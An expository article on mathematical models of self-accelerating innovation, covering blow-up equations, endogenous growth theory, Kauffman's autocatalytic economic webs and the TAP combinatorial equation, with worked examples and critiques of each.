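# Supercritical and increasing-returns models of technological innovation, and the evidence for them

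## How innovation can feed on itself: the basic ideas

Supercritical and increasing-returns models of innovation are mathematical models in which existing technology helps people make new technology, sometimes so strongly that the process speeds up without any outside push. They fall into two families. In the first, which comes from the work of the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, new goods are combinations of old ones, and variety multiplies once an economy has enough different goods to combine. The second belongs to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that explains technological progress by what happens inside the economy, especially research, whereas older theory took progress as given. In endogenous growth models, the stock of ideas already found affects how many more ideas a given research effort will yield, and the models' predictions depend heavily on the size of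 that effect.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg compared models of very rapid technological change, from rough sketches to full growth models and attempts to fit curves to historical data. Sandberg considered the most solid finding to be that even small increasing returns (output that rises more than in proportion to input) can produce radical growth in the models. Sandberg did not settle what he called the real issue, which is whether a model that resembles the real economy would behave the same way.

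### Three kinds of growth from one equation

A single equation is enough to show why small differences count for so much:

dX/dt = g·X^p

Here X is a stock, such as the number of technologies that people know how to make, and dX/dt is the amount they add to it per year. The positive constant g scales the yearly addition, and the exponent p determines how strongly that addition depends on the existing stock. If p = 0, the same amount is added every year. If p = 1, doubling the stock doubles the yearly addition. Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, g·X^(p−1), which falls as the stock grows if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

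To solve the equation, put everything containing X on one side, X^(−p) dX = g dt, and integrate from a starting value X₀ at time 0. For any p other than 1 this gives

X(t) = [X₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·g·t]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it gives X₀·e^(gt). Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, work through these cases for a stock of technological knowledge. Take X₀ = 1 and g = 0.02, so that the stock starts out growing at 2 per cent a year whatever the value of p. The solutions are then (1 + 0.01t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.02t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.01t)² for p = 1.5.

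| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With p = 0.5 the stock never stops growing, but by year 100 its growth rate has halved to 1 per cent. With p = 1 growth is exponential, and the stock doubles every 35 years. With p = 1.5 growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate rises over time. The first doubling takes about 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Because each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, even infinitely many doublings take a finite time, in this case 100 years.

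The general date follows from the solution. When p is above 1, the term in square brackets shrinks as time passes, and X becomes infinite when that term reaches zero. Setting it to zero and solving for t gives the blow-up time:

t* = X₀^(1−p) / (g·(p−1))

t* is 1 divided by the product of the initial growth rate and p − 1. If the initial growth rate is 2 per cent a year and p = 1.5, t* is 1/(0.02 × 0.5), or 100 years. Mathematicians call this point a finite-time singularity.

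Growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Sandberg gives the example of a stock whose growth rate rises only with its own logarithm, dX/dt = (1 + log X)·X. Starting from 1, it follows exp(e^t − 1), an exponential of an exponential, which quickly becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, the solution becomes exp(tan t), which does reach infinity in finite time. So we cannot tell from rising growth rates alone which kind of curve produced them.

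### Reading a blow-up

Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, gives an example with capital in place of ideas, in which output equals capital raised to the power 1.05. A 20 per cent increase in capital then raises output by a little over 21 per cent, and Solow thinks this departure from strict proportion might be undetectable in data. If the country invests a tenth of its output, and its capital is initially worth about one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. The date is sensitive to these assumptions, which imply that capital initially grows at 10 per cent a year. If capital is initially worth three years' output, the same formula gives 600 years.

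Solow adds that nobody should take such a calculation literally. He used it to criticize a group of growth models that needed an exponent of exactly 1. Growth fades away if the exponent is slightly below 1 and explodes if it is slightly above. To delay the explosion for a million years, the exponent would have to be indistinguishable from 1.

The measurement problem is at least as awkward as the theoretical one. With the starting values from the table, the stock after 50 years is 2.65 if p is 0.95, 2.72 if p is 1, and 2.79 if p is 1.05. Ordinary errors in counting technologies or estimating output would be larger than these differences. Yet with p at 0.95 the growth rate keeps falling forever, while with p at 1.05 the stock becomes infinite in year 1000.

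Hakenes and Irmen, following Solow, reject any model in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. In the simple equation, this rules out exponents above 1. They also require that knowledge shrink towards zero as one looks further back, without reaching zero at a definite date. Exponents below 1 fail this second test. For example, the p = 0.5 curve in the table, run backwards, reaches zero exactly 100 years before the start. Only p = 1 passes both tests, and there is no particular reason to expect p to be exactly 1.

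Sandberg objects that the tests are too strict, since they require a very abstract equation to hold for all time. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite time can describe past and near-future growth well, then stop applying when something the modeller left out, such as a shortage of materials or the time it takes to run an experiment, begins to limit growth. Physicists similarly take the singularities in the equations of gravity to mark the limits of the theory. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, also treat a singularity as an idealisation that does not occur in reality but signals a coming change of regime.

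That seems the better view, but if the equation fails before the blow-up, the blow-up date is not a forecast. The acceleration beforehand may still occur. Suppose that some limit stops the p = 1.5 process once the stock has grown a hundredfold. This happens in year 90, ten years before the blow-up date, and by then annual growth has already risen from 2 to 20 per cent. If the limit binds at a fourfold increase, annual growth has only doubled. How far away the limits are has to be established empirically, because it can't be inferred from the exponent.

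Modellers' preferences about the answer can also influence which equations they choose. Sandberg found that modellers usually seem to keep explosive growth out of published growth models by choosing equations that preclude it. Sandberg also warned that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit curves that contain one.

### Two kinds of threshold

The word "supercritical" comes from the physics of chain reactions. Suppose that 100 new items appear and that each leads, on average, to 0.9 further items. The next rounds bring 90, then 81, then about 73, and the process peters out after 1,000 items in all, counting the original hundred. If each item leads to 1.1 further items, the rounds go 110, 121, 133, and the fiftieth brings about 11,700, with no end in sight. A process is subcritical when each new item leads on average to fewer than one further item, and supercritical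 when it leads to more than one. (Kauffman also writes "supracritical" for the latter.)

A supercritical process can grow at a constant percentage rate. If the ratio stays at 1.1, each round is 10 per cent larger than the last, which is exponential growth. Growth is superexponential only if the ratio rises as items accumulate.

One of the two kinds of threshold is a diversity threshold, the number of existing goods above which new goods multiply. Suppose each new good leads, on average, to one further good for every thousand existing goods it could combine with. In an economy with 900 goods, each new good leads to an average of 0.9 more, so an isolated invention sets off only a short run of others. With 1,100 goods the average is 1.1, and new goods can multiply. An economy can cross the threshold of 1,000 slowly, by accumulating goods, or quickly, by opening its ports to foreign ones. Kauffman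 argues for a threshold of this kind.

A parameter threshold is a value of an exponent or ratio above which growth accelerates at any level of the stock. In dX/dt = g·X^p, the threshold is p = 1. If p is 0.9, percentage growth slows whether the economy has ten technologies or ten billion. If p is 1.1, growth accelerates from any positive starting point, and a larger stock only makes the blow-up happen sooner. With g = 0.02, it happens after 500 years from a starting stock of 1, and after about 250 years from a starting stock of 1,000. Crossing the threshold requires a change in how existing technology affects the creation of new technology.

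The two are easy to confuse because both sound like "enough innovation to take off". But we can't tell whether p exceeds 1 from evidence that an economy has a huge variety of goods, or work out a critical number of goods from an estimate of p.

A model can contain both thresholds. Sandberg describes an equation that Bettencourt and colleagues proposed for the growth of cities, in which part of a city's resources goes on upkeep, so that a loss proportional to size offsets some of the growth:

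dX/dt = a·X^p − b·X

When p is above 1, the stock grows only if X^(p−1) exceeds b/a. With a = 0.02, b = 0.04 and p = 1.5, the threshold is X = 4, so a stock of 3 shrinks towards zero and a stock of 5 accelerates towards a blow-up. An exponent above 1 therefore makes explosive growth possible, but it happens only if the stock starts above the threshold.

### Non-rival ideas and three meanings of "increasing returns"

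Economists have their own argument that innovation can feed on itself, which starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, distinguishes two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, which depends on the law as well as on technology. A lathe is both rival and excludable. A design for a lathe is non-rival, since any number of workshops can follow it at once, although a patent may make it partly excludable. The ability to add is rival, because it belongs to a person who can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

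Non-rivalry matters because it affects returns to scale, which describe how output changes when all inputs increase by the same proportion. Returns are constant if doubling every input doubles output, decreasing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles. Constant returns are a natural benchmark for rival inputs, because a firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory and staffing it with equivalent workers. The second factory can use the same ideas as the first. If doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, then doubling the ideas as well must more than double it, provided that better ideas are of any use.

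Romer illustrates this with a firm that makes computer disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds one factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage (Romer's text has "trillion", evidently a slip). A second factory with another 100 workers raises the total to 4 million megabytes. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would make 6 million megabytes. Doubling all the inputs, including the design work, therefore triples the output.

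These increasing returns arise in making goods from ideas that already exist. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, models them with the production function output = A^σ × labour, where A is the stock of ideas and σ measures the strength of the effect. Output per worker then depends on the whole stock of ideas, not on ideas per worker. One more computer makes one worker more productive, but the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive.

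Increasing returns in making ideas are a separate matter. They occur when existing ideas make new ones so much easier to find that, with research effort held constant, the growth rate of the stock of ideas rises. This depends on the exponent p, which growth economists write as φ. Jones separates it from σ by using another parameter, β = 1 − φ, for how fast ideas get harder to find. The two can vary independently. A new idea may be very valuable to every factory while the next one takes twice the work to discover, in which case σ is large but growth slows under constant research effort. Conversely, Jones describes a model in which knowledge is rival, like a machine, yet income per person grows exponentially because the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to research effort. An argument that progress will accelerate because ideas can be shared freely therefore also needs evidence about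 how much existing ideas help people find new ones.

"Increasing returns" also has another well-known meaning. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A technology with an early lead, perhaps gained by luck, attracts more users, and the economy can lock in to a design that was not the best available. Arthur later applied this idea to high-tech markets where a network of users is itself an advantage. The theory is about which technology wins a market, and lock-in can happen whether invention as a whole is speeding up or slowing down.

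## Kauffman's argument for a threshold of diversity

Kauffman first worked on thresholds of diversity in a theory of how life began. Cells depend on catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. In 1971 he suggested that life could have started without any molecule that copies itself, provided that a collection of molecules catalysed one another's formation. Such a collection is called an autocatalytic set if it can sustain itself from simple raw materials. *A History of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, 2019) describes Kauffman's first computer model, which joined and split chains of up to five units and gave every molecule the same small probability of catalysing any given reaction. Autocatalytic sets began to appear when that probability was about 0.003 to 0.005.

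In 1986 Kauffman and the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard simulated the growth of such a chemistry. Each new molecule made further reactions possible, and some of these had a catalyst and produced more new molecules. The growth almost always stopped when the probability of catalysis was low, and almost always continued without limit when it was high. They called these outcomes subcritical and supracritical.

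By then Kauffman was close to applying the idea to economies. His paper "The Evolution of Economic Webs" appeared in *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System* (1988), the proceedings of a 1987 workshop in Santa Fe. *The Origins of Order* (1993) added a more abstract model in which strings of symbols stand for molecules or goods. *At Home in the Universe* (1995), written for general readers, includes a diagram plotting the variety of an economy's raw materials against the variety of its means of production. A roughly hyperbolic curve separates subcritical economies from supercritical ones, so an economy with few kinds of raw material needs many means of production to cross it. In a text for the United Nations, Kauffman calls this theory over-simple.

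### Pairs, buttons and threads

The argument starts from the observation that people use goods to make other goods. In *The Evolving Web of Future Wealth*, Kauffman, Thurner and Hanel (2008) call a pair of goods productive if the two can be combined to make another, as a rope and a wheel make a tackle. Most pairs, such as a supernova and a fish, are not productive. A good can also help to make others without becoming part of them, as a hammer does when someone nails two boards together.

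The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of goods. N goods form N(N−1)/2 distinct pairs, so 1,000 goods form 499,500 pairs and 2,000 goods form 1,999,000. If a fixed proportion of pairs is productive, doubling the number of goods roughly quadruples the number of productive pairs and roughly doubles the number per good.

Kauffman argues that this leads to a sudden change by borrowing a result about random graphs, which are networks whose points are linked at random. In *Sub- And Supracritical Economic Webs And Growth*, a 2011 essay for the broadcaster NPR, he asks the reader to scatter buttons on a floor and tie random pairs together with thread. At first, lifting one button brings up one or two others. Once there are about half as many threads as buttons, the clusters start to merge into one giant cluster, as the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved around 1960.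 Each thread has two ends, so at this point each button has one thread on average. Following threads outwards from a button then leads, on average, to one new button at each step, which is the same critical ratio as in a chain reaction.

If each pair of N buttons has the same probability p of being joined by a thread, there are on average p(N−1)/2 threads per button. With p at 1 in 1,000, this ratio reaches one half, the threshold for a giant cluster, at 1,001 buttons. Adding buttons is therefore enough to produce a giant cluster without any change in p, which is why Kauffman expects a threshold of diversity. In an economy, the buttons are goods and the threads are ways of turning goods into other goods. Below the threshold there are only small, isolated clusters of technology, but Kauffman argues that above it a large web forms that sustains itself and keeps expanding.

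The analogy is looser than he suggests. He calls the change a first-order phase transition, like water freezing, but the giant cluster grows continuously from nothing. It holds about 31 per cent of the buttons when there are 0.6 threads per button, and about 80 per cent when there is one thread per button. Also, a single thread joins two buttons, but someone who has only one of a recipe's two inputs cannot use the recipe.

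An economy that sustains itself does not necessarily expand. Kauffman gives the example of an imaginary cook in prehistoric Peru who boils stew in a pig's bladder, using a pair of tied sticks to drop in hot stones. The bladder, stones, sticks and fire, together with the cook's labour, form a small autocatalytic set. But the set does not expand, because a bladder hung over the fire would burn, and so the cook can't improve the method without inventing something like pottery.

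### Does each good find more uses as the economy grows?

The most damaging objection to the chemical theory concerned its assumption that p, the probability that a given molecule catalyses a given reaction, stays fixed. In 1997 Shneior Lifson pointed out that the number of possible molecules grows exponentially with their maximum length, so a fixed p requires each molecule to catalyse an exponentially growing number of reactions. Lifson thought it more reasonable to assume that each molecule catalyses a constant number of reactions, and Kauffman's derivation fails under that assumption.

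The mathematician Mike Steel partly rescued the theory in 2000 by proving that the number of reactions each molecule catalyses need only grow as the square of the maximum chain length. His later work with Hordijk reduced the requirement to between one and two reactions per molecule, at least for chains of up to 50 units. These results depend on the many ways a long chain can form. A chain of n units can result from joining two shorter ones at any of n − 1 places, so reactions outnumber molecules by a growing margin as chains lengthen. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) works through a case in which each molecule has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catalysing a given reaction. Autocatalytic sets should then appear when the longest chains reach about 12 units and there are roughly 8,000 kinds of molecule, which matches simulations.

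Autocatalytic sets may form less easily among goods than among molecules. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (Hordijk and Kauffman, 2022) simulates an economy that starts with ten raw goods and invents new ones by combining up to four existing goods at a time. It follows the TAP equation, which adds goods in proportion to the number of combinations available. Each good has a fixed probability of serving as a tool in making each other good. The runs ended with about 1,250 goods on average. For half the runs to contain an autocatalytic set, a good had to serve as a tool in about 5.5 production processes on average. This requirement is higher than in chemistry because each good in the model has only one recipe.

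When sets appeared, they were large and often included nearly the whole economy. In one run with a higher probability of tool use, a set of 337 production processes appeared when there were 405 goods. Removing a single process usually did little damage, though in a few cases it destroyed almost the entire set.

Hordijk and Kauffman conclude that their results strongly support the view of the economy as an autocatalytic set. That seems too strong, since they assigned the tools at random and used no data on real goods. In the simulation, new goods also arrive at the same rate whether or not the tools to make them exist, so the autocatalytic set does not cause the growth.

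Lifson's objection applies here too, because a fixed probability means that each good gains uses as the number of goods grows. At 0.0044, a good serves as a tool in an average of about 0.5 processes when the economy has 125 goods, and in 5.5 when it has 1,250. Kauffman argues that something like this should be expected, because people find more uses for a thing when there are more other things around. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. That is plausible for screwdrivers, but the theory needs the average good to gain uses too, and to gain enough of them. The 2011 essay concedes that nobody knows how the number of productive uses grows with the number of goods, and therefore how large an economy has to be to cross the threshold.

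### Strings that rewrite strings

Kauffman's "grammar" models replace the threads with explicit rules. Each good is a string of 0s and 1s, and a table of rules specifies how one string changes another. For example, a string containing 000 might act on any other string containing 000 and replace those digits with 1010. This rule changes 110001 to 1110101. The new string contains sequences the old one did not, such as 111, so rules that had nothing to act on may now apply.

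An economy begins with a few strings, which are supplied afresh each year like a harvest, and the modeller applies the rules repeatedly to see which new strings appear. Few appear when there are few starting strings and few rules, but with more of either, the number of different strings can suddenly explode. This growth may never end, because strings can get longer. The rules are arbitrary, so the aim is to learn how most such grammars behave.

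### The model of 2005

Following individual strings soon becomes impractical, so Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *The phase transition in random catalytic sets* (2005), dropped the strings and kept only a count of goods. They start with a fixed list of d possible goods, of which a share x exists. Random rules determine which pairs of goods can make which goods. On average, ρ/2 different pairs can make each possible good, where ρ is the rule density. With ρ = 10, for instance, an average of five pairs can make each good.

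In the first step people try every pair of existing goods. A recipe works only if both inputs exist, which has probability x². The working recipes yield (ρ/2)x² goods, as a share of all possible goods, but a proportion x of these already exist. The first addition is therefore

Δx₀ = (ρ/2)(1 − x₀)x₀²

From then on, the only untried pairs are those that include at least one good from the latest step. The share of pairs that have just become available equals the latest increase in x², so each later addition is

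Δxₜ = (ρ/2)(1 − xₜ)(xₜ² − xₜ₋₁²)

With ρ = 10, a small difference in the starting point changes the outcome completely. The table gives the percentage of possible goods that exist after each step.

| Step | Starting from 5% | Starting from 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 13.7 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| 18 | 8.0 | 40.4 |
| 19 | 8.0 | 63.0 |

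The economy that starts at 5 per cent stalls at 8 per cent. The other also slows at first, and its additions shrink from 1.7 percentage points in the first step to 0.55 in the seventh before it takes off. The two would be hard to tell apart from the first few steps alone.

At step 20 the formula gives an impossible 106 per cent, because it counts a good twice if two new pairs can make it. A corrected model uses the probability that none of a missing good's recipes has just become usable, which is about exp[−(ρ/2)(xₜ² − xₜ₋₁²)]. This model still stalls at 8 per cent from the lower start, but reaches 99.3 per cent from the higher one. The threshold between these two outcomes is a start of about 5.5 per cent.

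The threshold depends on the ratio of each addition to the one before. This ratio is approximately ρx(1 − x), the average number of further goods that each new good leads to. With ρ = 10, it exceeds 1 once x passes 11.3 per cent. An economy can start at half that level and still reach it, because none of its original goods have yet been tried together and the first few rounds of invention raise x enough. Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, the ratio never exceeds 1 if ρ is below 4. In that case, the final number of goods increases with the starting number without a jump.

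The threshold can also be stated as a number of goods. While x is small the factor (1 − x) hardly matters, and without it the steps add up to

xₜ₊₁ = x₀ + (ρ/2)xₜ²

This settles down only if x₀ is at most 1/(2ρ). The probability q that any given pair is productive is about ρ/d, so the threshold is 1/(2q) goods. If one pair in a million is productive, an economy needs about 500,000 goods to take off. The threshold depends on q, which nobody has measured.

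Hanel and his co-authors compare the jump to the Industrial Revolution, the Renaissance and the Cambrian explosion, in which many new groups of animals appeared within a geologically short time. They do not fit the model to data from any of these events. The model can also produce only one jump. From an initial diversity of 6 per cent, growth rises from about 6 per cent a step around step 10 to 56 per cent between steps 18 and 19, then stops when the list of possible goods runs out. The model describes a transition from one level of diversity to another, so it can't be used to predict whether innovation will go on accelerating.

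The size of the jump is limited too. An economy just above the threshold has about 1/(2ρ) of all possible goods, so going on to make all of them multiplies its variety by roughly 2ρ. Kauffman's rough figures imply that variety has grown a millionfold over the past 50,000 years. A single jump could account for that only if ρ were about 500,000, meaning the average good could be made from 250,000 different pairs.

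### Cascades of collapse

In the 2005 model, goods never disappear. *Towards a physics of evolution* (Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, 2007) added the loss of goods to capture what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called gales of creative destruction, as when the car put an end to the buggy, the saddlery and the smithy.

They begin with an economy in which nearly every possible good exists, and remove some at random. A good survives if at least one of its recipes still works. Take a good with five recipes, each with two inputs. If a tenth of all goods vanish, each recipe fails with probability 19 per cent, and all five fail only about once in 4,000 cases. If half of all goods vanish, each recipe fails with probability 75 per cent, and all five fail in 24 per cent of cases. Each good lost this way can disable further recipes. Removing a few goods therefore causes almost no further losses, but removing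 more than a critical number sets off successive rounds of losses until most of the economy disappears.

Hanel, Klimek and Thurner (2007), in *Studies in the physics of evolution*, extended the analysis to goods that need more than two inputs, such as car engines and wine. Economies of such goods are harder to start and easier to destroy. With an average of five recipes per good, the corrected formula puts the starting threshold at about 20 per cent of all possible goods if each recipe needs three inputs, compared with 5.5 per cent if each needs two. Most modern products have many more than two inputs, so the two-input model probably makes take-off look easier than it is.

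When Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner added both random inventions and random losses, an economy near the threshold switched between low and high diversity. The sizes of its changes followed a power law, with many small changes and a few enormous ones. They note that firm bankruptcies also follow a power law. This is weak support for the model, because many unrelated processes produce power laws, and the number of firms that go bankrupt doesn't measure how many kinds of goods disappear. The exponent is also uncertain. The 2007 paper gives about 1, but Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, gives 1.5 when describing the same work.

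### Is Alberta subcritical?

Kauffman thinks that some present-day economies lie below the threshold. The 2008 article mentions an African country that exports little besides diamonds and cattle, and the Canadian province of Alberta, where he was living. Alberta sells oil, timber, wheat and beef, and has a small information technology industry that mostly serves the oil companies. It is also Canada's richest province, with stable government, sound banks, good infrastructure and educated people. Kauffman takes Alberta as evidence that the conditions development economists usually recommend are not enough for an economy to generate new kinds of goods. He asks where in Alberta capital would go if demand for oil fell.

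He builds a theory of development on this distinction. In this theory, poor countries are stuck in small, closed sets of technologies or depend on exports, middle-income countries grow in bursts as new but isolated sets appear, and rich countries grow steadily because they are supercritical. He advises small economies to join larger ones, as European countries have done. In *Towards An Augmented Understanding Of Economic Growth*, another of the 2011 essays, he calls the link between supercriticality and sustained growth a working hypothesis and says it may be false.

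The classification rests on impressions. Kauffman does not count the goods in Alberta or estimate how many new ones each of them leads to, and the 2008 article says only that these economies "appear to be subcritical". Alberta is also an awkward example for a theory about the variety of goods. Its firms can buy almost anything for sale anywhere in the world, so an inventor in Calgary has nearly as many things to combine as one in California. If Albertans nonetheless invent little, the likelier reasons are that oil pays better or that the relevant skills and customers are elsewhere. A diversity threshold would more naturally apply to economies cut off from trade, or to the world as a whole.

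### Random rules and possibilities that nobody can list

All these models assign their rules at random because nobody knows the real ones. Kauffman and his co-authors write in the 2008 article that they benefit mathematically from their "profound ignorance" of the economic web, because it forces them to treat the network as basically random. Hanel, Klimek and Thurner argue more carefully that even if we don't know which goods combine, we may know how many recipes a good has on average, and a random network with that average assumes nothing further.

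Not knowing the real network is a good reason to start with a random model, but it does not show that the real network behaves like a typical random one. A little structure is enough to move the threshold. Suppose that goods belong to two sectors of equal size, and that only goods from the same sector combine. If the average number of recipes per good is unchanged, an economy with all its goods in one sector needs only half as many goods to become supercritical, though the resulting growth will be confined to that sector. A specialised economy can therefore be supercritical when a more varied one is not, which is close to the opposite of Kauffman's advice.

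Kauffman answers that the theory describes what to expect across a whole family of possible networks. Erdős and Rényi explained why a giant cluster of buttons appears, without specifying which buttons are in it. Kauffman argues that the threshold likewise doesn't depend on what the goods are or how people make them. He calls such a result a "formal cause law", after Aristotle's term for the form of a thing as distinct from what brings it about. He expects models with less random rules to show the same transition, but the law's generality is still a conjecture because, as he notes, nobody has examined those models yet.

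The argument has a deeper conflict with another of Kauffman's ideas. He calls everything that could be made next from what exists now the adjacent possible, and he argues that nobody can list it in advance. The uses of a screwdriver have no definite number and no natural order, so no procedure can list them all. He tells a story, which he admits may not be true, about engineers designing the first tractor. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis they mounted it on, until one engineer saw that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. No list of the uses of engine blocks would have included that one. Kauffman concludes that we can't even assign probabilities to future inventions, because a probability requires a known set of possible outcomes.

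Yet the 2005 model begins with such a list. d cancels out of the model's equations, which therefore hold for a list of any length. But the starting threshold is a share of the list. If the list grows without limit while ρ stays the same, any finite economy has a share of practically zero and never takes off. Keeping the threshold at a finite number of goods requires fixing q, the probability that a random pair is productive, and Kauffman's own argument seems to rule out knowing such a probability.

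He replies that a model with a fixed list can still reveal statistical patterns in a process without one. This is reasonable up to a point. An ecologist can estimate the chance that the next beetle in a trap will belong to a new species without having a list of the undiscovered ones, and we could estimate q the same way from the record of past combinations. But that estimate would hold in the future only if q stayed roughly constant, and an invention like the tractor engine, which gives an old good an unexpected use, can change q.

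Kauffman acknowledges that the models also leave out whether anybody wants the new goods or can afford to make them, but he expects the threshold to survive when consumers and budgets are added. It might, but at a different level. If only one productive pair in ten makes something that people will pay for, q falls by a factor of ten and the threshold rises from 500,000 goods to 5 million.

In their 2008 article, Kauffman, Thurner and Hanel try to account for demand by counting niches, the openings that a good creates for others that complement or replace it. A television remote control would have been worthless in 1910, but television later created a niche for it. If each new good creates more than one new niche on average, the web of goods is supercritical. They suspect that it is, citing the computer and the car, which brought petrol stations, paved roads, motels and suburbs. But these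 are two of the most fertile inventions of modern times, and the average must also include goods that create few niches, such as the article's own example of the hula hoop, which made money for its producers but led to almost nothing else.

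## Growth by combination: the equation of the adjacent possible

Kauffman's 2005 model starts from a fixed list of possible goods and lets people combine only two at a time. In 2018 Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and two colleagues proposed an equation that needs no list and allows combinations of any size. They call it the TAP equation, after the theory of the adjacent possible. In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues fit a model of this kind to records of world output and US patents, and describe the Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion that was bound to happen.

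### The equation term by term

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)·Mₜ + Σ αᵢ·C(Mₜ, i), summed from i = 2 to i = Mₜ

Mₜ is the number of different goods at step t. The loss rate μ is the share of goods that disappear at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of different sets of i goods among the Mₜ that exist. The success rate αᵢ is the share of those sets that yield a new good in that step. Modellers usually let αᵢ fall as i rises, because ten things are harder to combine than two. Some versions start the sum at i = 1, so that a new good can come from a single existing one, as the watch came from the clock.

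As the number of goods grows, the number of sets of two or more goods grows much faster than the number of pairs. Ten goods form 45 pairs but 1,013 such sets, and twenty goods form 190 pairs but 1,048,555 sets. M goods form 2^M − M − 1 sets. Each good is either in a set or out of it, which gives 2^M possibilities, and subtracting the M single goods and the empty set leaves the sets of two or more.

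In the simplest case, every combination works at once and nothing disappears, so α = 1 and μ = 0. Two goods, A and B, yield a third, AB. These three form three pairs and one triple, bringing the total to seven. The next step gives 127 goods, and the one after that about 10^38. A fifth step raises 2 to that power, giving far more goods than there are particles in the observable universe.

### Why the blow-up comes so soon

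Lower success rates delay the explosion but don't prevent it. Suppose sets of every size have the same success rate α. One new good at least doubles the number of sets, because people can add it to any existing set and can also pair it with each single good. With M + 1 goods there are 2^(M+1) − M − 2 sets, which is M more than twice the old number.

If the first new good takes T steps to appear, the second therefore takes at most T/2, the third at most T/4, and so on. These waits add up to no more than 2T, so if time runs continuously the number of goods becomes infinite within 2T steps, where

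T = 1 / [α·(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)]

Two goods form only one set, so with α = 0.01, T is 100 steps and the limit is 200. When Cortês and colleagues ran the equation, the number of goods passed 10 billion, their mark for a blow-up, after 85 steps. The blow-up came this early partly because the equation lets fractions of a good combine, so 2.5 goods already form about 2.2 sets. If only whole goods count, the average waits for successive new goods are 100, 25, 9 and 4 steps, then shorter still, and add up to 141 steps.

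The starting number matters enormously. With α at 0.0001, the blow-up takes 7,800 steps from two goods and 20 steps from ten.

Cortês and colleagues also let the success rate fall by a factor of a for each extra ingredient. Starting from two goods, the blow-up then takes 18 steps if a is 10, 144 if it is 100, and 1,392 if it is 1,000. When a is large, nearly all new goods come from pairs, and the doubling argument no longer holds. For example, a hundred-and-first good raises the number of pairs by only 2 per cent. But the number of pairs still grows roughly as the square of the number of goods, and an exponent of 2 is well above the threshold of 1. Pairs are therefore enough to cause a blow-up, although larger combinations make it more abrupt. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, work out the case of pairs and get a curve that reaches infinity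 at a definite date.

### How losses create a threshold

Losses can prevent the explosion if they exceed additions at the start. Cortês and colleagues tried several loss rates, starting from two goods with α = 0.01. These produce an average of 0.01 new goods in the first step, while a loss rate of μ removes 2μ, so the critical loss rate is 0.005.

| Loss rate per step | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|
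| 0 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 94 |
| 0.004 | 167 |
| 0.0049 | 327 |
| 0.00499 | 504 |
| 0.004999 | 686 |
| 0.01 | never |

The loss rate has to be within one part in 5,000 of its critical value to postpone the blow-up to step 686. The balance between additions and losses is unstable. Close to it, any surplus of additions grows by about 1.3 per cent a step, so making the surplus ten times smaller delays the blow-up by only about 180 more steps.

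Adding losses to the equation also creates a diversity threshold. With α and μ both at 0.01, an economy of two goods dies out, while an economy of three gains 0.04 goods in the first step, loses 0.03, and goes on to grow explosively. An economy of ten goods adds more than ten per step, so no loss rate can stop its growth.

### Explosion or extinction

Goods come in whole numbers and inventions arrive irregularly, so Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, replaced the equation with a random process. In any short interval, each set of i goods has a small chance, proportional to αᵢ, of producing a new good, and each existing good has a chance proportional to μ of disappearing. Their version includes new goods derived from a single existing good.

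Without losses, the time to blow-up is the sum of the waits for each successive good. If new goods arrive at an average rate of λₙ when there are n of them, the average wait is 1/λₙ, and

average time to blow-up = Σ 1/λₙ, summed from n = M₀ to infinity

This sum is finite because λₙ grows at least as fast as n².

Their example starts with ten goods and sets αᵢ to 0.01^i, which makes λₙ equal to 1.01ⁿ − 1. The average time to blow-up is then 241.7 units, of which 241 pass before the number of goods reaches 500. Ten simulated runs that allowed at most four goods in a combination averaged about 250, so leaving out larger combinations makes little difference.

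Steel and colleagues give the standard deviation of the blow-up time as 12.3, which appears to be a mistake, though it doesn't affect the average. Their formula gives the variance as the sum of 1/λₙ². The first six waits alone give a standard deviation of 19, and the whole sum gives about 27.8. Their simulated runs had a standard deviation of 11.2, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

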